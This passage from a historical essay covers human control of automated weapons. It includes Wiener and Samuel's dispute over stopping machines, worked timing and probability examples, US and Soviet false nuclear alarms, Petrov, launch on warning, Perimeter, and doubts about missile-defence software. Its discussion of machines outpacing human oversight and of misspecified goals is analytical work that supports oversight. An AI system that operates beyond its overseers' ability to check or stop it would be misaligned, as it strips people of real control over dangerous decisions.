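The operator takes 6 seconds to notice that the track looks odd, 12 to check it against the list of friendly flights, 5 to decide and 4 to act. The total is 27 seconds, so his command arrives 5 seconds after the interceptor has hit. He has made no mistake, and all the equipment has worked. If he could not destroy the interceptor in flight, the point of no return would be the moment of firing, and he would be 17 seconds late.

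An engineer who knew nothing about the operator might try to improve the system by making it fire after 4 seconds instead of 10. It would then be better at hitting missiles, but the point of no return would come at 16 seconds and the operator would be 11 seconds late. Wiener asked instead that people's understanding of their machines grow in step with the machines' performance.

Suppose instead that the designers delay the shot by 6 seconds, so the system fires at 16 seconds. If the interceptor still flies for 12 seconds, it hits at 28, and the operator has a second to spare. But an object coming straight towards the launcher will be closer by then, so the flight will be shorter. If the object moves at 250 metres a second and the interceptor at 1,000, the flight takes 10.8 seconds, the interceptor hits at 26.8, and the operator is still a fifth of a second late. The designers would need to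 delay the shot by 6.25 seconds for the operator to be just in time.

People's reaction times also vary. If the operator's total time averages 27 seconds with a standard deviation of 4, and follows a bell curve, he will act within 22 seconds about 11 per cent of the time and within 28 seconds about 60 per cent of the time. If the flight time stays at 12 seconds, the delay makes him much more likely to act in time, but he will still be late in about two cases out of five.

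The delay is a disadvantage when the machine is right. A real missile travels another 1.5 kilometres in those 6 seconds, which leaves the crew less time to fire again if the first shot misses. Suppose that in 1,000 engagements the machine is wrong 10 times, and that the operator always recognises the mistake if he has time. The delay then saves about 5 friendly aircraft. The other 990 objects are real missiles, so if the delay lets even one extra missile in 200 through, about 5 more will reach their targets. If a missile strike is as bad as the loss of an aircraft, the delay then has no net benefit.

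More time also addresses only one of Wiener's grounds. If the operator's check takes 12 seconds because the screen shows a hostile symbol without a reason, displaying the reason might save more time than delaying the shot would add. If the system's rules define every silent aircraft as hostile, an operator who checks whether the machine applied its rules correctly will find that it did, and he could spend an hour checking and still not stop the attack. He needs evidence from outside the system.

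### Samuel's refutation

Samuel replied to Wiener in *Science* in September 1960. In the passages reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie", does not work by magic and has no will. He argued that, apart from an occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of a machine that people have not put in. Any intentions it seems to have, he wrote, are the programmer's own or subsidiary ones derived from them by rules the programmer specified.

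Samuel held this view even though he expected a lot from computers. According to Burck, he foresaw programs that would change their own rules, change the way they changed them, and design more powerful machines. But he insisted that no machine could do any of this until someone had shown it how, and that people would have to understand more before they could show it. People's control would therefore grow along with the machines' abilities.

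In its strongest form, Samuel's argument is that everything a computer does follows from its instructions and data, so when it does something unwelcome, an engineer can look for the fault or mistake that caused it. A machine without a will has no desire to keep running, so it won't resist someone who tries to turn it off. And saying that machines are slipping out of control excuses the people who wrote the program, bought it and put it in charge of something dangerous.

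Wiener had invited much of Samuel's criticism. Near the start of his article, he rejected outright the idea that a machine can produce only what has been put into it. He suggested that the novelist Samuel Butler's prophecy of machines dominating mankind was coming closer, and he compared clever machines to Greek slaves who had dominated their Roman masters. Samuel's reply works well against these passages. Newspapers seem to have been interested in the same passages. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a newspaper page from 1960 with a headline saying that IBM experts deny electronic brains threaten to take over man's world.

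Samuel was answering a point about will, but Wiener's argument about turning machines off is about information. It does not need the machine to have a will, and none of its seven steps involves one. In the timing example, the operator is still 5 seconds late even if Samuel is right about everything and the air-defence system has no will, has not malfunctioned and has followed its programmers' instructions exactly.

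Samuel's explanation of his own program supports Wiener's argument. He told Burck that the program beat him because its memory, accuracy and speed let it do in seconds an analysis that would take a man years, not because it used any technique unknown to man. This explains the program's victories without mystery, but it also means that a man could not check the analysis while the answer still mattered. Samuel expected people to gain control through understanding, and Wiener could have agreed but asked whether they would understand in time.

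Wiener and Samuel were closer on wrongly stated goals than either seems to have noticed. If a machine's output contains only what people put in, it also contains their mistakes. Samuel identified a machine's apparent intentions with the programmer's, "as specified in advance", but what a programmer specifies can differ from what he wants. In the war-game example, losing 40 cities would count as a subsidiary intention by Samuel's definition because it follows from the scoring rule, even though no programmer wanted it.

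Two of Wiener's three fables show the same thing. The broom and the monkey's paw are dangerous because they carry out orders literally and have no purposes of their own, which is roughly how Samuel described a computer. The genie of the *Arabian Nights* does have a will, since it had vowed to kill whoever released it. Samuel's remark about genies is a fair objection to that story, but it doesn't apply to the other two.

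Samuel never changed his mind. Commenting on an earlier and more cheerful paper of Wiener's, Samuel (1981) described Wiener's later attitude as an "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". He judged the fears largely unjustified because computers had contributed so much to human progress. This was reasonable for computers in general. But most of them kept accounts or handled records, where people can correct a wrong entry the next day, so their success is little evidence of whether a soldier can stop a weapon.

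In the same comments, Samuel endorsed Wiener's 1952 statement that the dangers of the machine come from our own stupidities in material form, not from an independent will. Wiener still thought so in 1964, when he said in the U.S. News & World Report interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?* that if man proved less clever than the machine, the result would be suicide, not assassination. He added that machines would not declare war unless people created a setup in which they could.

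The psychologist Steven Pinker later gave a similar reply to fears about artificial intelligence. He argued that stories of machines seizing power project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. In his view, natural selection gave such drives to a particular species of primate, and an intelligent system need not have them. This is a good reason to doubt that a machine would want to dominate people, but like Samuel's reply, it has no bearing on whether an operator can tell a friendly jet from a missile in 22 seconds.

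### Who is responsible?

Wiener agreed with Samuel that people remain responsible for what their machines do, but he feared that they would use machines to deny that responsibility. In *God and Golem, Inc.* he described a wish to shift the blame for a terrible decision onto chance, superiors, or a device that nobody fully understands but everybody assumes to be objective. Armies had long loaded some of a firing squad's rifles with blanks so that no soldier could be sure he had killed. Wiener expected the official who pressed the button in an atomic war to ease his conscience in much the same way.

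If Wiener was right, an off-switch can fail even when the operator has enough time and information. Others may blame an operator for stopping the machine if that turns out badly, but if he lets it run, he can say that he followed the system. Samuel's principle that the machine's intentions belong to its programmer does not solve this problem, because the operator can blame the programmer, who was not there and never saw the target.

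Burck describes a recent article in *Science* in which David Johnson of the University of Washington and Arthur Kobler, a Seattle psychologist, also worried that military computers might react so quickly that the people nominally making the judgments would have no time to make them. Burck thought they had a valid point, but he complained that they relied on supposition and assumed that people would take the worst possible course. He added that experts were already studying the problem of speed, and that a business that left its decisions to machines would soon lose to smarter competitors.

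The complaint about evidence also applies to Wiener, who offered fables, a board game and a hypothetical factory, but no case in which a military operator had acted too late. The point about competition is less convincing outside business. A company that trusts its computer too much loses money, and other companies learn from its failure. Wiener was mainly concerned about nuclear war, which might not leave anyone the chance to learn from the mistake.

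### Limits set beforehand

A better reply is that the operator does not have to stop the machine if its designers have already limited what it can do. In the timing example, they could require the system to get approval before firing at anything in a corridor reserved for friendly aircraft. This limit operates as fast as the machine does, and people can choose it calmly, weeks in advance, and test it. If the friendly jet is in the corridor, the operator's 27 seconds no longer matter, because the system won't fire without approval.

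Wiener considered a version of this idea in 1964, when fail-safe devices were in fashion. A fail-safe device ensures that if a machine breaks down, it does so harmlessly. If a pump has to fail, for example, it is usually better for it to empty itself of water than to explode. Wiener accepted that such devices were legitimate and useful against a danger that people already understood. He thought they had very little value against a danger that nobody had recognised, since no engineer would have known to provide for it. He concluded that they might be necessary to avoid a catastrophe but could not be sufficient.

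The corridor rule, for example, protects friendly aircraft that fly where they should. If no one foresaw that a jet with damaged navigation might drift out of the corridor, the rule won't protect it. Wiener noted that people usually pursue a goal by looking some way ahead, acting, and correcting themselves as difficulties arise. Someone who builds the whole process into a machine gives up those corrections, and so has to foresee every step.

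His objection is too broad, because some limits work even when nobody has foreseen the specific danger. The bottle factory could stop after every 100,000 bottles until its owner told it to continue. This would limit his losses whether the cause was a fall in demand, a new competitor or something he had never considered. The apprentice would have been safe with a broom that stopped after fetching ten buckets. Similarly, designers could make an air-defence system wait for the operator's permission after firing two missiles. Whatever had gone wrong with its classifications, it could destroy at most two friendly aircraft before the operator had to decide whether to let it fire again.

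A cap like this also makes step 7 of Wiener's argument less demanding. People who cannot stop a machine in time do not have to state its goal perfectly if they can bear the worst it could do within the cap.

Whether the cap is practical depends on what happens while the machine is stopped. The bottle factory loses some production while it waits for its owner. If the air-defence system has to fire one interceptor at each of 40 missiles, it will need permission 19 more times after the first two shots. At 27 seconds each, the permissions alone will take more than eight and a half minutes, and most of the missiles will have landed by then. A commander could raise the cap during a raid, but that would reduce the protection for friendly aircraft when they were most likely to be flying among the missiles.

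A single nuclear launch may do more harm than anyone can bear, so the only adequate limit is that the machine launches nothing without a person's approval. That person needs information and time to decide, and Wiener wanted computers to help. He told U.S. News & World Report that people needed systems to show them what would happen if they pushed the button and to tell them when not to push it, instead of systems to tell them when to push it.

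Wiener had a similar arrangement in mind for translation, in which a machine would propose versions of a sentence and a human expert would choose among them. A translator can do this because he knows both languages and can recognise a bad sentence, but Wiener pointed out that nobody had comparable experience of atomic war.

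## False nuclear alarms and launch on warning, 1960–1988

In the decades after Wiener raised the problem of stopping machines, American and Soviet warning systems sometimes indicated that a nuclear war had begun. Officers had a few minutes to judge whether a display was right. They could err by believing a false alarm (a missed fault) or by dismissing a real attack (a false stop).

### The moon over Greenland, October 1960

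American radar operators had to deal with false alarms even before they had radar for detecting missiles. *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972* (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, 1975) describes a 1958 test of the Distant Early Warning Line, the chain of northern radars that the Summer Study had recommended. Bombers and tankers made 73 flights through its zone, and the main radars detected all of them. But the automatic alarm on those radars went off about 9,750 times, and operators judged only 14 per cent of the alarms genuine. Clouds, ice and electronic interference probably caused many of the others. A second type of radar sounded up to four false alarms a minute, and its operators lost confidence in it.

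The first American radar for detecting long-range missiles began operating at Thule, Greenland, in September 1960. It had a range of about 3,000 miles and could give roughly 15 minutes' warning. On 5 October it picked up echoes from the moon that looked like a possible missile attack. A radar pulse takes about 0.03 seconds to travel 3,000 miles and back, and about 2.6 seconds to reach the moon and return. By then the radar has sent many more pulses, and if the equipment matches the late echo with a recent pulse, the moon will look like a much nearer object.

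The system should also have predicted impact points for real missiles, but it predicted none. NORAD (the joint American and Canadian air-defence command) and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, treated the alarm as false. It is unclear how many minutes the officers needed to decide this. Investigators identified the moon as the cause only afterwards. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's presence in New York that week also made an attack less likely.

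Popular accounts are more dramatic. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, writes that the radar signalled a massive attack with 99.9 per cent certainty, and Time's *Reaching for the Moon* describes "a frantic flap" across the continent, with bombers poised on their runways. These accounts are hard to reconcile with the fact that two commands dismissed the alarm because an expected sign of attack was missing. If a screen did show 99.9 per cent, the number could at most have measured how well the echoes matched the pattern the program was designed to detect, not the probability that the Soviet Union was attacking.

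### Training data and a faulty chip, 1979–1980

By 1979 the United States had two main ways to detect a missile. Satellites picked up the heat of its motor soon after launch, and ground radars later tracked the missile itself. NORAD's computers in Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, combined the reports and sent the results to SAC, the Pentagon and a reserve command post. Some satellite and radar data also went to those posts without passing through NORAD.

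On 9 November 1979, NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack when the simulation got into the live warning display. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute that collects declassified records, screens showed 1,400 missiles approaching. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979) is a set of memos containing the official explanation to President Carter. Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, wrote that NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was simulated. But within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed that the satellites were working normally and showed no launches. The radars were also working, and had detected none of the 200 or more submarine-launched missiles on NORAD's display.

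Brown said it took less than six minutes from the first alarm to reach a firm judgement that it was false. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes from the appearance of the test data. Meanwhile, ten fighters had taken off, and the aircraft from which the president was supposed to command a nuclear war had left without him.

Accounts also differ on whether nuclear forces reacted. The Union of Concerned Scientists says missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that nobody had ordered a higher alert for any nuclear force. Brown had a motive to be reassuring, but his version deserves more weight because he wrote it within weeks of the event, in a top-secret memo to a president who could check it.

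The best-known story about the November 1979 alarm may actually describe the alarm of 3 June 1980. In a memoir extract included in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), Robert Gates, later Secretary of Defense, says that William Odom, a military assistant, woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning. Odom reported 250 Soviet missiles, then 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from telephoning President Carter when Odom reported that the other warning systems showed nothing. Gates blames exercise tapes, which suggests November 1979. But the June alarm began at 2:26 a.m. in Washington, Odom monitored the emergency conference that night, and the fault that caused the alarm produced numbers like 2,200.

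Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) reconstructed the June alarm in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and 18 seconds later it showed more. SAC called NORAD, whose staff had no sign of a launch. SAC's controller still ordered bomber crews to start their engines, because his instructions were to do so at any indication of an attack. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles. After a while, the Pentagon's screens showed submarine-launched missiles as well.

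All the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. Officers gave three reasons:

- The satellites and radars had detected nothing.
- The numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack.
- SAC and the Pentagon were seeing different attacks.

The Pacific Command's airborne command post still took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat, because the emergency conference had triggered its departure.

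The cause was a 46-cent chip. NORAD constantly tested its lines by sending the other posts a message in the same format as a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's own staff had no display of the outgoing messages, so they could not see what SAC was seeing. On 6 June engineers ran the equipment in the same configuration to find the fault, and reproduced it. The false warning went out over the live lines, and SAC's crews started their engines again.

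Brown told Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Alerts* (1980) that NORAD had stopped using that computer as its main source of warnings while engineers worked on it. NORAD also changed the test message so that it no longer resembled a warning, and gave its staff a display of outgoing messages. New instructions required SAC's duty officer, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's data with the direct feeds before alerting the bombers. The fix for the 1979 fault was a separate test centre, which cost $16 million according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO.

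These alarms spread the furthest of many. In 1979 and the first half of 1980, officers held 3,703 routine conferences and another 147 to judge detections that might have threatened North America. They went on to a "threat assessment conference", which brings in more senior officers, only four times. Two of these were about the November and June alarms, one was about a decaying rocket body, and one was about real Soviet missiles on a training flight. Officers never convened the next level of conference, which includes the president.

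Hart and Goldwater thought officers had handled the false data well but noticed "an air of confusion" afterwards. They asked whether the same officers could have recognised a real attack if stray data had come just before it. An enemy who knew about the faults might have hoped that stray data would keep officers from recognising its attack.

### How much one alarm should count for

An example with invented figures shows why the second source of evidence mattered so much. Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000, and a sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks but gives one false alarm per 1,000 days. When the alarm sounds, the chance of an attack is only about 1 per cent.

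Over 100 million days there would be 1,000 attacks, and the sensor would detect 990 of them. It would also give about 100,000 false alarms, so only about 1 per cent of its roughly 101,000 alarms would be real. Even with a very good sensor, nearly all the alarms would be false because attacks are so rare.

If a second sensor has the same figures and its errors are independent of the first's, both sensors would detect about 980 of the 1,000 attacks, and both would give a false alarm on the same day only about 100 times. If both sound, the chance of an attack is 980 out of 1,080, or about 91 per cent. If only the first sounds, and the second is working and has had time to detect an attack, the chance falls from 1 per cent to about 1 in 10,000. Officers were in roughly that position in November 1979 and June 1980.

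A second display fed by the same faulty computer adds no evidence of an attack. If the computer wrongly reports 200 missiles, both screens will show 200 missiles, and the chance of an attack is still 1 per cent. Operators may nevertheless mistake the second screen for independent confirmation. In June 1980 the random fault happened to show SAC and the Pentagon different attacks, which helped to expose it, but a more consistent fault would have shown them both the same attack.

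Suppose the two sensors are only partly independent, and 1 per cent of one sensor's false alarms have a cause, such as shared software, that also sets off the other. The chance that an attack is under way when both sound then falls from 91 to about 47 per cent. If the shared fraction is 10 per cent, it falls to about 9 per cent. In a 1970s study cited by the National Security Archive (2019), analysts at the aircraft company McDonnell Douglas called the probability of matching false alarms from two different kinds of sensor "infinitesimal". That is reasonable for the sensors themselves, since clouds that reflect sunlight don't produce radar echoes of missiles, but much less safe for the computers and communication lines that handle their data.

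The probability of attack after an alarm also depends on the starting estimate. If someone in a crisis put the chance of attack on a given day at 1 in 1,000, one alarm from the same sensor, with the same false-alarm rate, would raise it to about 50 per cent.

### Petrov's satellite warning, September 1983

A Soviet officer faced an alarm in such a period. The National Security Archive (2018) has published records showing that in 1983 some Soviet political, military and intelligence leaders feared, to varying degrees, a Western first strike under cover of NATO exercises. Since 1981, the KGB's main concern had been signs of a coming nuclear attack.

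On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the command centre for the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites. The system reported an American missile launch, then four more. Petrov had to tell his superiors whether the warning was real, and after some minutes he reported a false alarm. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, that he did not trust the new system, and that ground radars had detected nothing. Soviet investigators concluded that sunlight reflected from high clouds had triggered the warning.

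Several parts of the story are disputed. It rests mostly on the recollections of Petrov and his superior, General Yuri Votintsev, published after the Soviet Union fell, and not on an official report like Hart and Goldwater's. Petrov's accounts vary in how sure he was that the alarm was false, and in some interviews he put the odds at about even.

The larger dispute is over whether Petrov saved the world. He had no authority to launch missiles, and his report was one input to his superiors, who would probably have looked for radar confirmation. If he had called the attack real, they might still have rejected the warning, though they would have had less time and a qualified officer telling them to believe it. Nobody can say how likely they would have been to launch.

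His reasons also differ in strength. Radar can detect a missile only some minutes after a satellite can, so if he decided early, the lack of a radar detection was weak evidence of a false alarm. His point about the five missiles was sensible, but a real attack could begin with a few missiles aimed at the leadership.

### Near misses as evidence

Brown found the 1979 alarm reassuring. He told Carter that the systems had "worked as designed" and that human judgement could override computer mistakes. Hart and Goldwater reached a similar view of the June 1980 alarms and denied that the country had been close to launching a nuclear war. GAO, however, testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The two judgements are compatible because starting bomber engines falls far short of launching missiles but is still a reaction to an attack that did not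 exist.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, had a more basic objection, according to the National Security Archive's summary. He thought officials blamed a cheap chip or a wrong tape for faults in their own design of the system, and had persuaded themselves it was foolproof. The same alarms could have had worse consequences during Soviet missile tests or a political crisis. Brown's own record offers some support for Sagan's view. Brown assured Carter in 1979 that such an incident could not recur, but within seven months an unrelated fault put false missiles on the same command posts' screens. He then warned that another malfunction might cause another false alert, but still saw "no chance" of anyone taking an irreversible step.

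The alarms show that officers can reject a false warning when they have independent evidence and several minutes to examine it. This is good evidence against the idea that people will obey any display. The alarms are much weaker evidence of how often officers would fail. If the four alarms were independent and equally hard, a failure rate of 53 per cent would still produce four successes in a row one time in 20. But they were not equally hard, and they are not a random sample, because a failure might have left no one alive to record it.

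None of the alarms came under the worst conditions, either. All three American alarms came in peacetime, and each lacked some sign that a real attack would have produced. Officers also knew that waiting a few more minutes would probably do little harm, but a commander who plans to launch on warning cannot count on that.

### Launch on warning

Launch on warning means firing nuclear missiles when sensors indicate an attack, before any warhead has landed. "Launch under attack" sometimes implies waiting for better confirmation, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff defined the two terms identically during the Cold War.

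By the 1970s, some American officials feared that the Soviet Union would soon be able to launch a surprise attack that destroyed most of the underground silos housing American Minuteman missiles. Firing the missiles on warning would get them out of their silos before Soviet warheads arrived. In 1968, SAC's planners had called this "the best military answer" to one version of the threat, though they recognised that it was politically unacceptable.

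Bombers had never forced this choice because, as Wainstein and colleagues point out, SAC could send them up on an ambiguous warning and recall them if the warning proved false. A Minuteman missile could not be recalled once launched.

The more persuasive argument was deterrence. Brown, then president of the California Institute of Technology, argued in 1970 that a Soviet planner who thought the silos might be empty would find an attack on them "relatively risky and unattractive". By this reasoning, the United States would benefit from being able to launch on warning even if it never intended to. Analysts at RAND wanted the capability for the same reason, but advised against announcing it as a policy. Under President Reagan's directive on nuclear planning, the United States would not rely irrevocably on launch on warning, but was to leave Soviet planners uncertain.

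The most direct objection to launch on warning was the risk of false alarms. In 1969 a White House analyst reported that half the initial reports from one type of long-range radar were false. Odom argued in the autumn of 1979 that the warning systems were "just not good enough" to establish that the silos were under attack. He added that the planned retaliation would hit Soviet silos that were already empty, and that its explosions might destroy American missiles arriving later. Paul Nitze, a hawkish arms negotiator, had called launch on warning "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis, though he admitted that vulnerable missiles might force the country into it. Robert McNamara, Secretary of Defense in the 1960s, reportedly said he would rather have 10,000 Minutemen, so that enough would survive an attack, than launch on warning.

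The timetable strengthens these objections. A missile from the Soviet Union took about 30 minutes to arrive, and satellites could detect it soon after launch. The northern radars gave about 15 minutes' warning. RAND estimated that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. A president who wanted radar confirmation would therefore have at most eight minutes to hear the evidence, consult and decide. A president who acted on satellite data alone would have up to 23 minutes but only one kind of evidence.

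McDonnell Douglas's analysts assumed a much slower process that would take the whole 15 minutes, with 11 for the launch crews and four for decoding and sending messages. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who became a leading critic of the practice, estimated that the launch itself took three minutes at most in the early 1970s. A missile from a submarine close to the coast could arrive sooner than any of these figures allow.

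Suppose that starting a nuclear war by mistake would be 100 times as bad as losing the silo-based missiles in a war that has already begun. By the same reasoning as for the air-defence operator, a president should then launch only if he is more than about 99 per cent sure that an attack is under way. In the example, warnings from two independent sensors justify 91 per cent confidence on an ordinary day, which is not enough. In the crisis example they justify 99.9 per cent, which is enough, but only if the sensors' errors really are independent.

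The factor of 100 is open to argument, and planners who thought the silos essential would choose a smaller one. The best reason for a large one is that the United States also had missiles on submarines, which a surprise attack could not easily destroy. As long as the submarines could fire, a president who waited would lose weapons but could retaliate, which made the risk of launching on warning hard to justify. Successive administrations still kept the option, partly because their war plans called for destroying Soviet missiles and command posts quickly.

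### Perimeter

In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for retaliating after an attack had killed its leaders. According to the National Security Archive, a few officers in a deep bunker could use it only under certain conditions, such as nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and loss of contact with the political and military leadership. They could then launch rockets that would fly over the country and transmit launch orders to the missiles in their silos.

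On the best available evidence, Perimeter was semi-automatic, with officers in the bunker making the final decision, although it is often described as a machine that would have destroyed the world by itself. Soviet designers considered a fully automatic version, but people who worked on the programme have said that the leadership rejected it. Russian authorities have not released the documents that would settle how much freedom the officers had or what has happened to the system since.

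The officers were in the loop but poorly placed to judge, because their superiors would be silent and they would have little evidence beyond what the system showed them. As with Eisenhower's advance authority for air-defence weapons, leaders had made most of the decision beforehand. Blair was uneasy that the arrangement left launch orders to so few people "with so much automation".

But Perimeter may also have reduced the pressure to launch on warning, because leaders who were confident that retaliation would follow even if they were killed could wait to see whether a warning was real. Perimeter also required nuclear explosions, so a false alarm caused by a reflection from a cloud would not have met its conditions. Whether it made accidental war more or less likely depends on how reliably it could detect explosions and on what the officers would have done if communications had failed by accident.

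### Clifford Johnson's lawsuits

Clifford Johnson, who worked with computers at Stanford University, challenged the American policy of launch on warning in court in the 1980s. He argued that the policy left so little time that computers would in practice make the decision to launch, and that this unconstitutionally took the decision away from Congress, which has the power to declare war, and from the president. Federal courts dismissed his claims without deciding whether his description was accurate, because they regarded nuclear strategy as a matter for the elected branches.

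The claim is hard to sustain if taken literally. Hart and Goldwater found that trained people evaluated the data at every step and that only they could order a response. But Johnson's weaker point is close to Wiener's. If a president has eight minutes and everything he knows about the attack comes from computers, his approval adds a safeguard only to the extent that somebody can notice that the computers are wrong. A critic inside the Carter administration thought a president could decide to retaliate within a few minutes but "shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so".

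### Commitments on human control

The United States, Britain and China have publicly committed to keeping nuclear use under human control. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Congress later made it US policy that artificial intelligence should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out such a decision. Britain said in 2022 that it would keep human political control of its nuclear weapons at all times, however it used artificial intelligence. In November 2024, Presidents Xi Jinping and Joe Biden jointly affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

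These are political commitments that outsiders cannot verify. The American one is the broadest because it also covers the information that reaches the president, where the faults of 1979 and 1980 occurred. But none of the three sets a minimum time for the decision or requires a second, independent source of warning. In June 1980 people read the displays, held the conferences and controlled every weapon, and they would still have been in control if they had believed the false warning from the faulty chip.

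## Scientists divided over automatic missile defence, 1967–1988

A president who wanted radar confirmation before launching on warning had at most eight minutes to decide. A defence that shot down missiles while their engines were still burning would have left less than two minutes. Its designers therefore expected computers to make most of the decisions, and computer scientists argued for two decades about whether anyone could rely on the programs.

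### Decision times by flight phase

Engineers divided an intercontinental missile's half-hour flight into four phases, and the approximate times below are for the large missiles of the 1980s.

| Phase | Length | What happens | What limits a human decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boost | 3 to 5 minutes | The engines burn and are easy to see | Interceptors must arrive before burnout |
| Post-boost | Several minutes | A small upper stage releases warheads and decoys one by one | Targets multiply with every release |
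| Midcourse | About 20 minutes | Warheads and decoys coast through space | Nobody can easily tell them apart |
| Terminal | Under a minute | Warheads fall through the atmosphere | Almost no time is left |

The boost phase is the best time to attack, because one hit destroys all of a missile's warheads. In an illustrative case, the engines burn for 180 seconds. Satellites and computers need 40 seconds to detect the missile above the clouds and calculate its course, and an interceptor orbiting 500 kilometres away needs another 83 seconds to reach it at 6 kilometres a second. That leaves 57 seconds for a decision. Borning (1987), a computer scientist at the University of Washington, estimated that there would be about 90 seconds to act after a launch was detected, with virtually no possibility of a decision by national leaders.

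An attacker can also shorten the boost phase. If the engines burned for only 100 seconds, the interceptor in the example would arrive 23 seconds late even if the computer fired it at once. *SDI* (1988), a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, predicted that faster-burning Soviet missiles would eventually force the United States to use directed-energy weapons such as lasers, whose beams reach their targets almost instantly.

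In midcourse, a crew would have 20 minutes to tell warheads from decoys, but people could do little in that time. If 5,000 warheads flew with ten decoys each, the crew would have to sort 55,000 objects, or about 46 a second. Even an officer who had the full 20 minutes to examine one object might not know what to look for.

Light decoys slow down in the atmosphere and fall behind the warheads, which solves the decoy problem. But suppose a defence waits for this until the warheads are 60 kilometres up, and must hit them above 10 kilometres. A warhead descending at 25 degrees and 7 kilometres a second passes between those heights in about 17 seconds. If the interceptor flies for 10 seconds, about 7 seconds are left for everything else.

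### The anti-ballistic-missile debate of 1969

In 1967 the Johnson administration announced a missile defence called Sentinel, meant mainly to stop a small Chinese attack. In 1969 President Nixon turned it into Safeguard, to protect Minuteman silos. Safeguard had long-range interceptors for use above the atmosphere and short-range ones for the last seconds before impact, both with nuclear warheads.

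Most of the scientists who publicly opposed missile defence were physicists, who argued that decoys and the effects of nuclear explosions on radar would defeat it. A smaller group, Computer Professionals Against the ABM, argued that its computer program would fail. The best-known computer scientist to write about the problem was J. C. R. Licklider. He had worked on SAGE as a psychologist and later run the Pentagon's main computing research programme, so he was not hostile to computers or the armed forces.

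Licklider's doubt rested on how large programs become dependable. Programmers never find all the mistakes before a program is put to use. They repair it as it goes wrong in use, often for years. A missile defence could not go through this process, because using it for real would require a nuclear attack.

SAGE had been late and troublesome, but its crews could check its tracking against the aircraft that crossed North America every day. Missile defenders could practise on real missiles only in test flights, which their own side arranged with a few missiles at a time. They could also simulate an attack, but the people who wrote the simulation would make the same assumptions about the enemy as those who wrote the defence software.

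The computer specialists' arguments had less influence than the physicists'. In *Arguments that Count* (2013), the main history of the subject, the historian Rebecca Slayton attributes this partly to the state of computing as a discipline. Physicists could support their objections with calculations that other experts accepted, while computer specialists had plenty of bad experiences with large programs but no agreed theory yet for turning those experiences into predictions.

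In August 1969 the Senate split evenly on an amendment to stop Safeguard, and the Vice President voted against the amendment. A treaty with the Soviet Union then limited both countries' defences, and the Army ran a single Safeguard site in North Dakota for a few months before closing it in 1976. No missile ever attacked the site, so Licklider's doubt was never tested.

### The president's part in the decision

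In March 1983 President Reagan asked scientists to find a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The resulting research programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), soon became known as "Star Wars". Planners considered weapons in orbit and on the ground that would attack missiles at every stage of flight, starting with the boost phase.

At a Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing in April 1984, officials discussed who would give the order to fire. Robert Cooper, who directed the Pentagon's advanced research agency, acknowledged that boost-phase weapons might have to fire too soon for anyone to consult the president, which could leave the decision to a computer. Senator Paul Tsongas asked whether anyone had told the president that he was out of the decision. George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser, said he certainly hadn't. When Senator Joseph Biden asked what would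 happen if the president made a mistake, Cooper suggested that technology might make such a mistake impossible.

Cooper's first answer was accurate about the timing. His second, that a machine could keep a president from making a mistake, assumed that the machine would be right, but the senators were asking whether it would be.

A president could still make some decisions in advance, as Eisenhower had done with nuclear air-defence weapons. In other testimony to Congress, Lieutenant General James Abrahamson, the director of SDI, suggested putting important parts of the system under automatic control only during a crisis. Borning objected that a crisis is the worst possible time for an accidental activation.

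To compare the two positions, suppose that the system would activate by mistake once in 1,000 days and that a decade contains ten days of crisis. If it were always automatic, it would activate by mistake three or four times a decade, nearly always in peacetime. Abrahamson's rule would prevent the peacetime mistakes but would not change the risk during the ten days of crisis, which is about 1 per cent a decade. If a mistake in a crisis were about 364 times as bad as one in peacetime, the rule would remove only half of the expected harm. Crises may also make mistakes more frequent and more dangerous. Forces on alert move about and test their equipment, which creates more activity for sensors to misread, and an adversary on alert may take a mistaken activation for preparation for an attack.

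### Parnas's argument

David Parnas, a computer scientist who had spent more than eight years on software for military aircraft, resigned from SDI's panel on battle-management computing on 28 June 1985. He enclosed eight short essays with his resignation letter, and the computing profession's main American magazine reprinted them as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985).

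Other computer scientists had already made similar objections. *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (Finn and DuPont, 2020) describes how Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility grew out of a 1981 mailing list about nuclear war at a Xerox research centre in California. One of the group's founders had worked on SAGE. Its members argued about whether to object on moral and political grounds or only on technical ones. It is harder to suspect Parnas than the group's members of choosing technical arguments for their persuasiveness, because he had helped develop the A-7 attack aircraft's battle computer program and was still a consultant to the Navy (New York Times, 1985).

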